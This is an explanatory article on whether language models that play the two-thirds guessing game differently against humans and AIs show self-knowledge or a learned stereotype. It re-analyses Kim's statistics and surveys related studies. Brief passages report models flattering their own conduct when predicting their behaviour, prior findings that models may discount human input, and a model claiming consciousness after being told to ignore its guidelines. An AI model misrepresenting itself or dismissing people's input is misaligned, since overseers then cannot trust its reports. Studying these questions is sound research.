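# Do AI Systems That Rate Their Own Rationality Know Themselves or Apply a Built-in Bias?

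## What is in dispute when an AI rates its own rationality?

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Models often behave as if they were more rational than people, and sometimes more rational than other models. Researchers disagree about why. A model might be acting on some information about itself, or it might be repeating ideas about machines and people that it picked up in training. In the second case, it would rate itself just as highly even if it were much worse at reasoning.

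Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Many of them guessed about 20 when Kim told them their opponents were humans, and 0 when Kim told them their opponents were "AI models like you", though the rules were the same.

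Kim took the difference as a sign of self-awareness. Marginal Revolution's *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), a blog post about the study, called the results interesting but did not accept the word "self-aware". The dispute is roughly over what produced the guesses, since the guesses themselves are on record.

### What a guess of 20 or 0 implies

If everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, and a player who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. If all the other players reason the same way, the average will be 33.3 and the right guess is 22.2. A third step gives 14.8. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes in working out what the others will do. The guess after k steps is 50 × (2/3)^k.

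| Steps taken | Guess | Average expected from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 (random play) | no expectation |
| 1 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| without end | 0 | 0 |

No finite number of steps reaches exactly 0, but everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If the highest guess is above 0, two thirds of the average must be lower than that guess, so whoever made it could improve their chances by guessing lower. This argument applies to every outcome except the one in which everyone guesses 0.

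In practice, though, the best guess isn't necessarily 0, because it depends on who the other players are and how many steps ahead they reason. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people in a classroom. With the two-thirds rule, the average guess in the first round was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Two thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so a player who guessed the equilibrium of 0 would have been far from the target.

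A guess can therefore reveal a belief about the other players. If a player in a large group is aiming at two thirds of the average, a guess of g implies an expected average of 1.5g. A model's guess of 20 against humans implies an expected average of 30, which is a little lower than the average among Nagel's players. The same model's guess of 0 against "AI models like you" implies an expected average of 0, and so a belief that those opponents will follow the reasoning all the way to 0 and expect everyone else to do the same.

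The group has to be large because a player's own number counts towards the average. With 15 players the correction is small. If the other 14 average 50, the exact answer is 32.6 instead of 33.3. With two players the formula is useless, since the lower number always wins and 0 is a safe choice whatever the opponent is expected to do. Kim's prompts didn't state the number of players, so inferring beliefs from those guesses requires assuming that the model answered as if the group were large.

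The level-k description also contains a self-ranking. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) describes each player as believing that everyone else is exactly one level below. Someone who guesses 22.2 is therefore treating the other players as one step behind. At 0 the ranking disappears, because a player who expects an average of 0 is treating the others as equals. So a model that plays 0 against models like itself is ranking them as its equals and placing the whole group above the humans.

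### Why a model's word about itself is weak evidence

The guess only implies a self-assessment, which here means any judgement a model makes or implies about its own ability, rationality or knowledge. Asking the model how rational it is would be simpler, but the way developers build these systems makes that a problem.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and code. *The persona selection model*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine that must be able to write like the people and fictional characters in its training text to predict them. In the later stages, developers train the network on a much smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well, and then adjust it towards the kinds of answers that human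 raters prefer. According to Anthropic, this later training refines the character that speaks, called the Assistant, which is distinct from the system that produces it.

The last layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions and background facts that whoever runs the service usually places ahead of the conversation. It can supply information one might expect the model to be able to state without it. In a quick experiment described in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt. They could name their family but not their version or their size within the range, which the system prompt supplies in an ordinary chat window.

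A model's fluent statement about itself may therefore have come from any of these layers. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it had written it. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the wording until it felt right, but Gemini had no means of reading aloud. A human poet might well have given that account, and the training text contains many such accounts by people. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes such text as a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, which a model can follow whether or not it is one.

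Researchers can sometimes trace what a model says about itself to specific training text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in text used to train small open models. The phrase never appeared in a pretraining collection that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, and it appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in a more recent one. In the dialogues that developers used to turn one of the models into an assistant, it appeared between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. That assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 attempts when Šekrst asked it plainly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The largest model in this work had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, so the exact rates may not carry over.

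The general problem seems to carry over. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, including some frontier systems, to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then compared the predictions with what the models did. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the same models saw those questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Asking models about themselves did not make the predictions more accurate, but it did make them more flattering. Working from descriptions alone, the models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general.

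Most of those tests were about conduct, and a model could in principle not know how it behaves while having a fair idea of how well it reasons. Still, they are a good reason to prefer evidence from a model's behaviour to its own testimony. The guessing game is attractive because it provides such evidence without requiring the model to describe itself. But it only partly avoids the problem, because the words "AI models like you" may evoke the same general idea of AI that a direct question would.

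### Self-awareness without consciousness

"Self-awareness" also suggests a question about inner experience, which is separate. Functional self-awareness means having information about oneself and using it. A phone that measures its battery and dims the screen at 10 percent has a very small amount of it, but people don't conclude from this that the phone feels anything.

The researchers on both sides mostly mean this modest kind. Kim states that the study measures functional self-awareness and makes no claim about subjective experience. Lindsey also sets aside the question of experience. Comșa and Shanahan define introspection as an accurate report that an internal state helped to cause, and they write "internal states" where philosophers would often write "mental states" so that the definition does not imply consciousness. Someone could be sure that a model has functional self-awareness without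 knowing whether it experiences anything. The two sides disagree about whether a model's rating of its own rationality draws on information about that particular model.

### Two readings of the same guess

The dispute is over where a model's rating of its own rationality comes from. On the self-knowledge reading, the rating depends on information the model has about itself and would change if the model changed. On the built-in-criteria reading, it comes from labels, stereotypes or standards that the model learned in training, so it would stay the same even if the model's abilities changed.

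A model that guesses 20 against humans and 0 against "AI models like you" could be using information about its own ability or relying on a stereotype about AI. The two explanations predict different guesses if engineers damage the model's reasoning, so that it and its copies stop after two steps and guess around 22, but leave its name, its system prompt and the question unchanged. A model with information about its own ability should no longer expect an average of 0 from models like itself, while a model that relies on a stereotype should still expect 0, because the question still contains the word "AI".

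Lindsey uses the same kind of test, called grounding, for reports about single internal states: "if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly". Applying it to a general ability is messier. The damaged model might give a higher number simply because it can no longer work the game through to 0, in which case its guess would change with its ability without the model using any information about itself. A change in the guess is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the self-knowledge reading. Asking the model separately what average it expects from its own kind would help, since reporting an expectation takes much less reasoning than playing well.

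### Where a self-assessment could come from

The two readings differ on what a self-assessment depends on. It could depend on at least four sources, and these do not divide evenly between the readings.

One possible basis for a self-rating is current access to internal states. While working on a problem, the network might carry some signal of how far along or how shaky its reasoning is, and its self-rating might depend on that signal. This is the plainest support for the self-knowledge reading, because a weaker model would have different signals to report. Researchers disagree about whether models have such access. Lindsey finds an unreliable form of it in some Claude models, while Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider the evidence insufficient.

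A model could produce these ratings from a general stereotype of AIs and humans, without any access to its own workings. Human writing is full of logical computers and emotional people, and a model that absorbed the contrast could apply it to any opponent with the right label. This supports the built-in-criteria reading. Kim treats a lower guess against AIs in general as a possible stereotype, and looks for self-modelling only in any further effect of the words "like you". Blandfort and Pawar's results also fit a stereotype, since their models' answers about themselves described other models' behaviour almost as well as their own.

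Another possibility is that the model applies a standard of quality that happens to suit its own style. Raters' preferences shape how a model writes, and plausibly also what it treats as good reasoning, such as working through a problem in explicit steps. A model that uses this standard will rate its own reasoning highly, whether or not it can identify the reasoning as its own. This also fits the built-in-criteria reading, except that the ratings would fall if the model's style changed, though not if it began to reach wrong conclusions in the same careful steps.

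Learned facts about oneself are hard to classify. Developers can train a model to state its name, its maker or its strengths, and the statements may be true. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that description, without inspecting its own architecture. Unlike a stereotype, this kind of information is about the particular model, and in that respect it supports the self-knowledge reading. But it was fixed at the time of training. If the model's abilities changed afterwards and nobody updated the facts, the self-assessment would not change, which fits the built-in-criteria reading.

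Updating a model's information about itself is difficult. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

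## What did the guessing-game study find?

Kim's study came out in late 2025 and covers 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the then-new GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Kim wrote three versions of the two-thirds game, which described the other players as humans, "advanced AI models" or "advanced AI models like you". Every model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 guesses. There were no real opponents. Kim compared each model's guesses across the three versions and did not score them against anyone else's.

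### How a model qualified as self-aware

Kim defines self-awareness as "the capacity to differentiate strategic reasoning based on opponent type". To test for this, Kim took the median of each model's 50 guesses in each version of the game. A model passed if its median was reliably higher against humans than against either kind of AI, and at least as high against other AIs as against AIs like itself.

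"Reliably" refers to a permutation test. Kim pooled a model's guesses from two versions, shuffled them into two random groups 10,000 times, and counted how often the gap between the groups' medians was at least as large as the real one. If that happened in fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles, the real gap counted as reliable. Kim did not require a reliable gap between other AIs and AIs like the model itself, so a model could pass while treating those two kinds of opponent identically.

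Twenty-one of the 28 models passed. Twelve of them had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI, and the other nine came down in stages. The typical model among the 21 guessed 20 against humans, 0 against other AIs and 0 against AIs like itself. These are the medians for twelve of the 28 models:

| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs like itself | Kim's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
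| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | self-aware |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | self-aware |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 0 | 0 | self-aware |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 | self-aware |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 | self-aware |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 15 | 10 | self-aware |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 15 | 14 | not self-aware |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 | not self-aware |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 | not self-aware |
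| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 | not self-aware |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | not self-aware |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | not self-aware |

GPT-4.1 nano's median guess was 0 against every type of opponent, the same as o1's against AIs, and it failed because it didn't play differently against humans. Kim describes it as playing strategically without modelling its opponents. That is a fair description of its play, but it is little evidence about the model's self-knowledge, because a model could represent its own reasoning accurately and simply assume that people reason just as far.

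Kim also concludes that self-awareness emerges as models become more capable, since most of the models that failed were older or smaller. But some of those failures look more like limited reasoning than a lack of self-awareness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku had median guesses of 50, 33 and 22 respectively against every opponent, the results of zero, one and two steps of level-k reasoning. A model that always stops after one step will guess 33 against any opponent, however it would rate its own rationality. The trend also isn't entirely consistent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed even though the earlier Claude 3 Opus passed.

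### The gap between humans and AIs

The models guessed lower when playing against other AIs than against humans, and this was by far the largest effect in the study. Averaged over the medians of the 21 models, the gap was 15.6 points (d = 2.58). The statistic d is the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation across models, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large.

All 21 models that passed Kim's test had this gap, because passing required it. But the gap doesn't depend on leaving out the models that failed. A new calculation with all 28 models in Kim's full table gives an average gap of 12.4 points, and none had a lower median against humans than against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite failed the test but also guessed reliably lower against other AIs than against humans, which brings the number of models that drew this distinction to 23.

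Kim takes the gap to mean that the models have "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning", and warns that such models might discount what people tell them. The models do rank humans below AIs, but their estimate of humans is rather generous in absolute terms, since a guess of 20 implies slightly more strategic reasoning than Nagel's players showed.

### Kim's case for self-modelling

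A model can rank AIs above humans without placing itself in that ranking. Kim's argument for self-modelling therefore depends on the further drop in guesses between "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". If the word "AI" alone explained the lower guesses, adding "like you" should make no difference. Guesses did fall further, and in the same order across 21 quite different models, so Kim concludes that the pattern reflects "systematic self-modeling rather than surface-level pattern matching to linguistic cues".

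The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could be among the 21 only if its median against AIs like itself was no higher than its median against other AIs. The extra drop, called the self gap below, is also small. It averages 1.15 points over the 21 models (d = 0.65) and is 0 for the twelve models that had already reached 0 against other AIs.

Kim addresses those twelve zeros by comparing mean guesses. GPT-4.1, for example, had a median of 0 against both kinds of AI, but its mean guess was 5.10 against other AIs and 0.86 against AIs like itself. It sometimes guessed well above 0 against other AIs, but did so less often or by a smaller amount when the prompt added "like you". Twenty of the 21 models had a higher mean against other AIs than against AIs like themselves. The exception was o1, which guessed 0 every time.

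Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the study on Marginal Revolution, rejected the term "self-aware" without giving reasons, but Kim's pass mark is a good reason to reject it. Twelve of the 21 models earned the label with no self gap in their medians, so they mainly showed that they play differently against humans and AIs. The term "opponent awareness" would have described that result just as well and left open whether the models have any view of themselves.

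It is also unclear which opponents "like you" refers to. Variengien found that a model may know its family but not its version or size, which leaves it little basis for deciding which opponents resemble it. If the phrase means exact copies, the guesses can be checked for accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo's median guess of 10 against AIs like itself implies that it expected them to average 15, but its own guesses in that version of the game averaged 9.0. For Claude Sonnet 4, the implied expectation was 12 and the actual average was 7.7. By this check, both models ranked their own kind above other AIs but still underestimated it. GPT-5 had a median of 0 and an average of 0.01, so its expectation was almost exactly right.

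### Does the self gap survive a wider test?

Kim tested the self gap with a paired t-test, which divides the average gap by its uncertainty. With 20 or 30 models, a result above about 2 would be unusual if there were no real effect. The medians of the 21 self-aware models give t = 2.97, which looks convincing.

Kim admitted only models whose self gap was zero or positive to this group, and then tested whether the group's average self gap was above zero. Even if "like you" had no effect and the medians varied at random, the average would be positive, because Kim's rule would remove the models whose gap happened to be negative. The usual interpretation of t assumes that the data haven't been filtered this way.

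The simplest remedy is to put the excluded models back. The figures below are calculated from the medians and means in Kim's full table, but the comparison itself is not in Kim's paper.

| Models included | Number | Average self gap | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim's self-aware group, medians | 21 | 1.15 | 2.97 |
| All models, medians | 28 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| All except Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, medians | 27 | 0.91 | 2.90 |
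| All models, means | 28 | 1.12 | 2.89 |

With every model included, the average self gap in the medians falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Almost all of that change comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median guess was 3 against other AIs and 15 against AIs like itself, a gap of minus 12. No other model had a gap larger than 5 in either direction. Without Flash-Lite, the t-statistic returns to about 2.9.

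A defender of Kim's result could argue, with some justification, that one strange model shouldn't decide the matter. A median can change a lot when a model's answers fall into two clusters, and Flash-Lite's mean rose by 6.2 points, about half as much as its median. Using means for all 28 models, including Flash-Lite, gives a self gap of 1.12 points and a t of 2.89. The direction of the gaps in the medians also supports the result, since ten models have a positive gap, two have a negative one and sixteen have none. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

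Flash-Lite's disagreement with the hypothesis isn't a good enough reason to leave it out altogether. Kim calls its result "broken self-reference" and attributes it to the model's small size, yet several other small models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, stayed in the group. Flash-Lite's self-reference may also have been working. It was a cheap, lightweight model, and the prompt described the other AIs as "advanced". If it had some information about its own limits, it might well expect models like itself to reason less deeply than advanced ones, and so guess higher against models like itself, as it did. This could easily be an accident of the prompt's wording, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell. Still, Kim's definition would class a model that accurately rated itself below its rivals as lacking self-awareness.

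The selection problem therefore has little effect on the human gap, where t = 8.3 across all 28 medians. It does weaken the claim that models rank themselves above other AIs. These models probably tend to guess slightly lower when the prompt adds "like you", but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on whether the analysis uses medians or means and on how it treats one Google model. All these t-values are also somewhat too high because they treat the models as independent. The 28 models come from three companies, and some, such as GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, probably share much of their training.

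Kim's reported numbers contain some smaller inconsistencies. In the text, Kim counts eight models with a positive self gap in their medians and one with equal medians above 0. In the full table, nine models have a positive gap, and none of its 21 models has equal medians above 0. Claude Opus 4.1 has the smallest of the nine gaps, a quarter of a point, which may explain the miscount.

The summary table in at least one version of the paper also has slightly lower figures than the 21 models' medians produce. It gives d = 2.42 for the human gap, and a self gap of 1.07 points with d = 0.60 and t = 2.81. Kim lists these tests with 21 degrees of freedom, which is right for 22 models (21 models would have 20). Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash to the 21 gives a human gap of 15.2 points and a self gap of 1.08, very close to the table's figures. Kim may have calculated the summary before moving Gemini 2.0 Flash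 out of the group, which it failed to qualify for only because its median against AIs like itself was half a point too high. None of this changes the conclusions much.

### The floor at 0 and other limits

Kim acknowledges three limits. The study uses a single game, so the results may not extend to other kinds of self-awareness, such as recognising oneself or remembering one's past. They may also depend on details of the prompt, including the phrase "like you", the required answer format and an instruction to take a deep breath and think step by step. And a model that already guesses 0 against other AIs can't guess lower against AIs like itself.

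The floor matters most because it hides any gap between how the strongest models rank themselves and how they rank other AIs. Twelve of the 21 models would have produced the same medians whether they ranked themselves far above other AIs or exactly level with them. Kim suggests using games that can better distinguish among the strongest players, such as repeated games or games in which players lack some of the information.

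Even above the floor, points are an uneven measure of how highly a model ranks itself. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4 both had a self gap of 5 points. Under the level-k formula, GPT-4 Turbo's drop from 15 to 10 is about one extra step of reasoning, from three to four, while Claude Opus 4's drop from 8.25 to 3.25 is more than two extra steps, from about 4.4 to 6.7. Averaging the gaps in points, as Kim does, treats the two as equal and gives less weight to differences near 0, where the more capable models tend to be. The conversion doesn't work for the twelve models at the floor, because a guess of exactly 0 has no finite number of steps.

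The study also had no neutral prompt that left out who the opponents were, so it is hard to know whether "humans" raised the guesses or "AI" lowered them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which frontier models guessed around 18 in beauty-contest games where people guessed about 37. The models in Kim's study typically guessed 20 against humans, which is close to 18. That may be near their ordinary guess, in which case the word "AI" caused most of the gap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

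### Related work since the study

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the three prompts by December 2026, although Kim released the guesses, the models' reasoning and the code. Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the method but don't respond to Kim.

Teo ran the two-thirds game on a single family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo also varied the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are), the numerical precision, whether the model had received assistant training, and whether the prompt sounded neutral, cooperative or competitive, for a total of 360 combinations. The type of opponent stayed the same, so the results can't confirm or refute the gaps Kim reported.

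Teo also had the models play a public goods game, in which four players repeatedly decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The models contributed more when the prompt said the game had no fixed end, which looks strategic. But they didn't cut their contributions when the prompt identified the last round, even though there was no future cooperation to protect. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and retrieve a level of play associated with it, without working through the specific situation. If Kim's models did something similar, the labels "humans" and "AI models" could each have led them to retrieve a different level of play.

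A more basic worry is that the game is famous. Researchers quoted in PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* chose it for their own comparison of people and models because it has been tested on people for decades. Much of that literature is presumably in the models' training text. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, argue that choices in such well-known games may therefore reflect memory rather than reasoning. They cite work in which models kept playing a game's familiar strategy after researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer the equilibrium.

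The researchers use less familiar games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for choosing numbers a certain distance from their neighbours' numbers. The right answers for successive depths are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence jumps back up twice, a model can't produce it by subtracting the same amount each time. The two-thirds game lacks this safeguard, since its guesses only fall. When rounded to whole numbers, those guesses also stop being distinct after nine steps, since nine, ten and eleven steps all give 1 and anything deeper gives 0.

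Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on this game and three adapted ones. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally chose the right move, even at a depth of ten. They did much worse when they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Their mistakes came from using the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating the best reply.

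This is partly reassuring for Kim's study because it suggests that capable models can turn a belief about an opponent into a matching move, so a guess of 20 or 0 may well reflect such a belief. But Kim's prompts gave only the opponent's type, and the models had to supply the depth of reasoning themselves. Remembering explanations of the game could have helped, since these often give both 0 as the answer for perfectly rational players and a number around 22 as a good guess against real people. A model that remembered both numbers would still have to classify AIs as perfectly rational.

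## Does playing differently against AIs require any view of oneself?

People also guess lower when they believe their opponents are AIs. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the two-thirds game for money in groups of three. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. The students weren't AIs, so a belief about their opponents was enough to lower their guesses without any view of themselves as AIs.

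The belief was wrong, because both models (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50 when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave them the same task. The mistake was harmless because in a group of three, any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

The students guessed higher against other students than against AIs, and so ranked AIs above people, as Kim's models did. If people and models each favoured their own kind, the students should have guessed lower against other students. The simplest explanation is that both picked up the same idea about computers, the students from the culture around them and the models from text.

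Kim found that more capable models were more likely to qualify as self-aware, and the students showed a similar pattern. About 36 percent of the strongest strategic reasoners chose 0 against the models, compared with 10 percent of the rest. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the paper's counts of the strong reasoners are slightly inconsistent. Still, awareness of being an AI can't explain the students' pattern, because they are human.

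The gap is smaller and less certain for the students than for the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models than against people, but more than a third guessed higher. The round against the models also came after all the rounds against people, so some of the drop may come from practice. In one session of 18 students, the matching game against people was the first task. Without that session, the students' gap shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant.

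Other experiments with people have had mixed results. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, found that people overestimated AI when they competed against players with AI guidance, and reasoned more deeply as a result. But *Not Yet* (2026) reports little evidence that people changed their strategies when a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, included entries from models. People may adjust to AI opponents only when a game has an obvious "rational" answer to move towards, as the two-thirds game does.

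### Do models overrate people?

If a model bases its guess on beliefs about its opponents, the accuracy of those beliefs matters. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this outside strategic games. They took 9,831 choices between two gambles from a large dataset of human decisions and asked models which gamble a person would pick. The textbook choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

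People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.28 when the prompt asked for an immediate answer. So GPT-4o treated people as near-perfect calculators mainly when it reasoned step by step, perhaps because it worked out the right answer itself and then attributed it to them.

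Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose for itself in the role of a participant, and the correlation was 0.90. So on gambles, the model did not predict that people would choose less rationally than it did. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, it made less rational predictions, which were closer to what people had actually chosen. Changing the label was enough to change the predictions, and GPT-4o presumably didn't need a view of itself to rank people above monkeys.

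These models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. Psychologists have found that people make this mistake too, interpreting other people's choices as if they were rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer someone's preferences from a choice, its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97.

The best evidence on the guessing game itself comes from *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*), which gave five models the conditions of 16 classic experiments with people, 50 times each. Every prompt described human opponents, so these guesses can't serve as the neutral baseline that Kim's study lacks. The table shows the average guesses in five versions of the two-thirds game, with 18 or 24 players. A cognitive reflection test measures whether someone resists an intuitive but wrong answer.

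| Opponents in the prompt | People's average | Two thirds of it | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
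| People with low cognitive reflection scores | not given | not given | 27.9 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| People with high cognitive reflection scores | not given | not given | 8.5 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Alekseenko and colleagues find that the models usually guess lower than people do, and conclude that models expect more sophisticated competitors than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a news item about the study, adds that the models end up playing "too smart" and losing. But the winning number is also lower than people's average, so it is fairer to compare the models' guesses with two thirds of that average.

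By that standard, the models erred in both directions. Of the 15 guesses that could be compared with a human average, eight were too low and seven were too high. All five models overrated the undergraduates from various faculties, though GPT-4o missed the target by only 2.5 points. Four underrated the first-year economics students, and three underrated the conference audience. The models seem to have recognised which groups were more sophisticated but misjudged how much difference that made.

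Whether the models in Kim's study overrated people also depends on which people they were predicting. They typically predicted that humans would average 30, which is too low for Nagel's players but almost exactly right for the first-year economics students.

A model can rank humans below AIs and still overrate humans, because the ranking depends only on how its two beliefs compare, not on whether either is accurate. The typical model that passed Kim's test expected other AIs to guess 0 on average, but the mean guesses in Kim's full table average 8.6 across all 28 models when they were told they were playing against other AIs. Compared with the actual guesses of those models and Nagel's players, the typical model overrated both AIs and humans but ranked them correctly. The correct ranking doesn't settle where it came from, since it could still be a stereotype that happens to be true.

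### The same gap between two kinds of people

The last two rows of the table weaken Kim's interpretation the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed about 25 against people with low cognitive reflection scores and 0.4 against people with high ones. This gap is as large as the one between humans and AIs in Kim's study, though none of the opponents here were AIs. Any description that suggests a very logical opponent seems able to push the guess towards 0, and "AI" may be one of many such descriptions.

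How well a model makes this distinction also depends on its size. In the same study, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters guessed 35.0 against low scorers and 30.3 against high scorers. The version with 405 billion guessed 32.1 and 9.7. Kim's trend with capability may therefore reflect how well models adapt to a description of their opponents, not self-awareness.

The comparison is complicated because Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A guess of 25 against low scorers could reflect the model's belief about them, or the model could be playing the part of a low scorer. This distinction mattered less for the researchers' aim of simulating a human participant.

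### Does a guess reveal a belief at all?

All of these comparisons treat a guess as a reply to an expected average. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, give a reason to be careful about this assumption. They trained simple statistical tools, called probes, on the internal activity of three open models to recover facts about the game, such as how often an opponent chose each move or which card an opponent held. In about 95 percent of games, the models would have earned more by acting optimally on the information the probes recovered.

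The probes were also more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. This weakens the most obvious remedy, asking a model what average it expects, because its answer might poorly reflect the information it has.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It examines a model's written reasoning in repeated games where each player cooperates or defects, and finds a link between beliefs and actions in most of the games. When the opponent copied the model's previous move, the model learned to cooperate if it identified this strategy, but tended to keep defecting if it didn't.

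The format may partly explain the difference. In their repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues told the models to answer with only a single letter, which left them no room to reason from a belief to a move. Kim asked for the reasoning before the number, which is closer to the second experiment. Kim's guesses probably do reflect beliefs about the opponents, but small differences between the guesses are weak evidence.

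Models can also form good beliefs about an opponent without any label. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people and models over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with predictable habits. The strongest models won more often than people did. The researchers then searched for short programs that reproduced each player's choices, and the one that best fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the one that best fitted people. Kim's models had only a phrase about the opponent, with no history of play to learn from.

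### Playing against copies

The students' choices are relevant only to the gap between humans and AIs. Kim's case for self-modelling depends on the further drop from "other AI models" to "AI models like you". Two simple calculations, not in Kim's paper, help show what that drop could mean.

The first concerns ties. If all the players are exact copies and choose the same number, they tie, whether the number is 0 or 60, so deeper reasoning gives nobody an advantage. A player told that the others are "like you" might still guess closer to 0, because a player who expects everyone to think alike, but isn't certain of it, has a reason to pick the one number from which nobody gains by switching. In that case the phrase would make the opponents more predictable without making them more rational.

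Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason, but four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Barak and Costa-Gomes point out that players who all choose the same number split the prize, whatever the number is. If a model lowers its guess because it expects cooperation, the lower guess is not a ranking of the players' rationality.

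This argument holds strictly only if the copies make identical choices. Kim's settings left some randomness in the answers, and most models gave a range of guesses. When copies differ, they no longer all tie, and a lower guess is often an advantage. The argument also assumes some self-reference, since the model has to expect others to do what it does, but the model doesn't need to know whether it is good at reasoning.

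The second calculation generalises the comparison between the average a model expects from its own kind and how it plays. A model that averages m against models like itself expects them to average 1.5m, but if they are copies of it, they will average m. These are equal only when m is 0.

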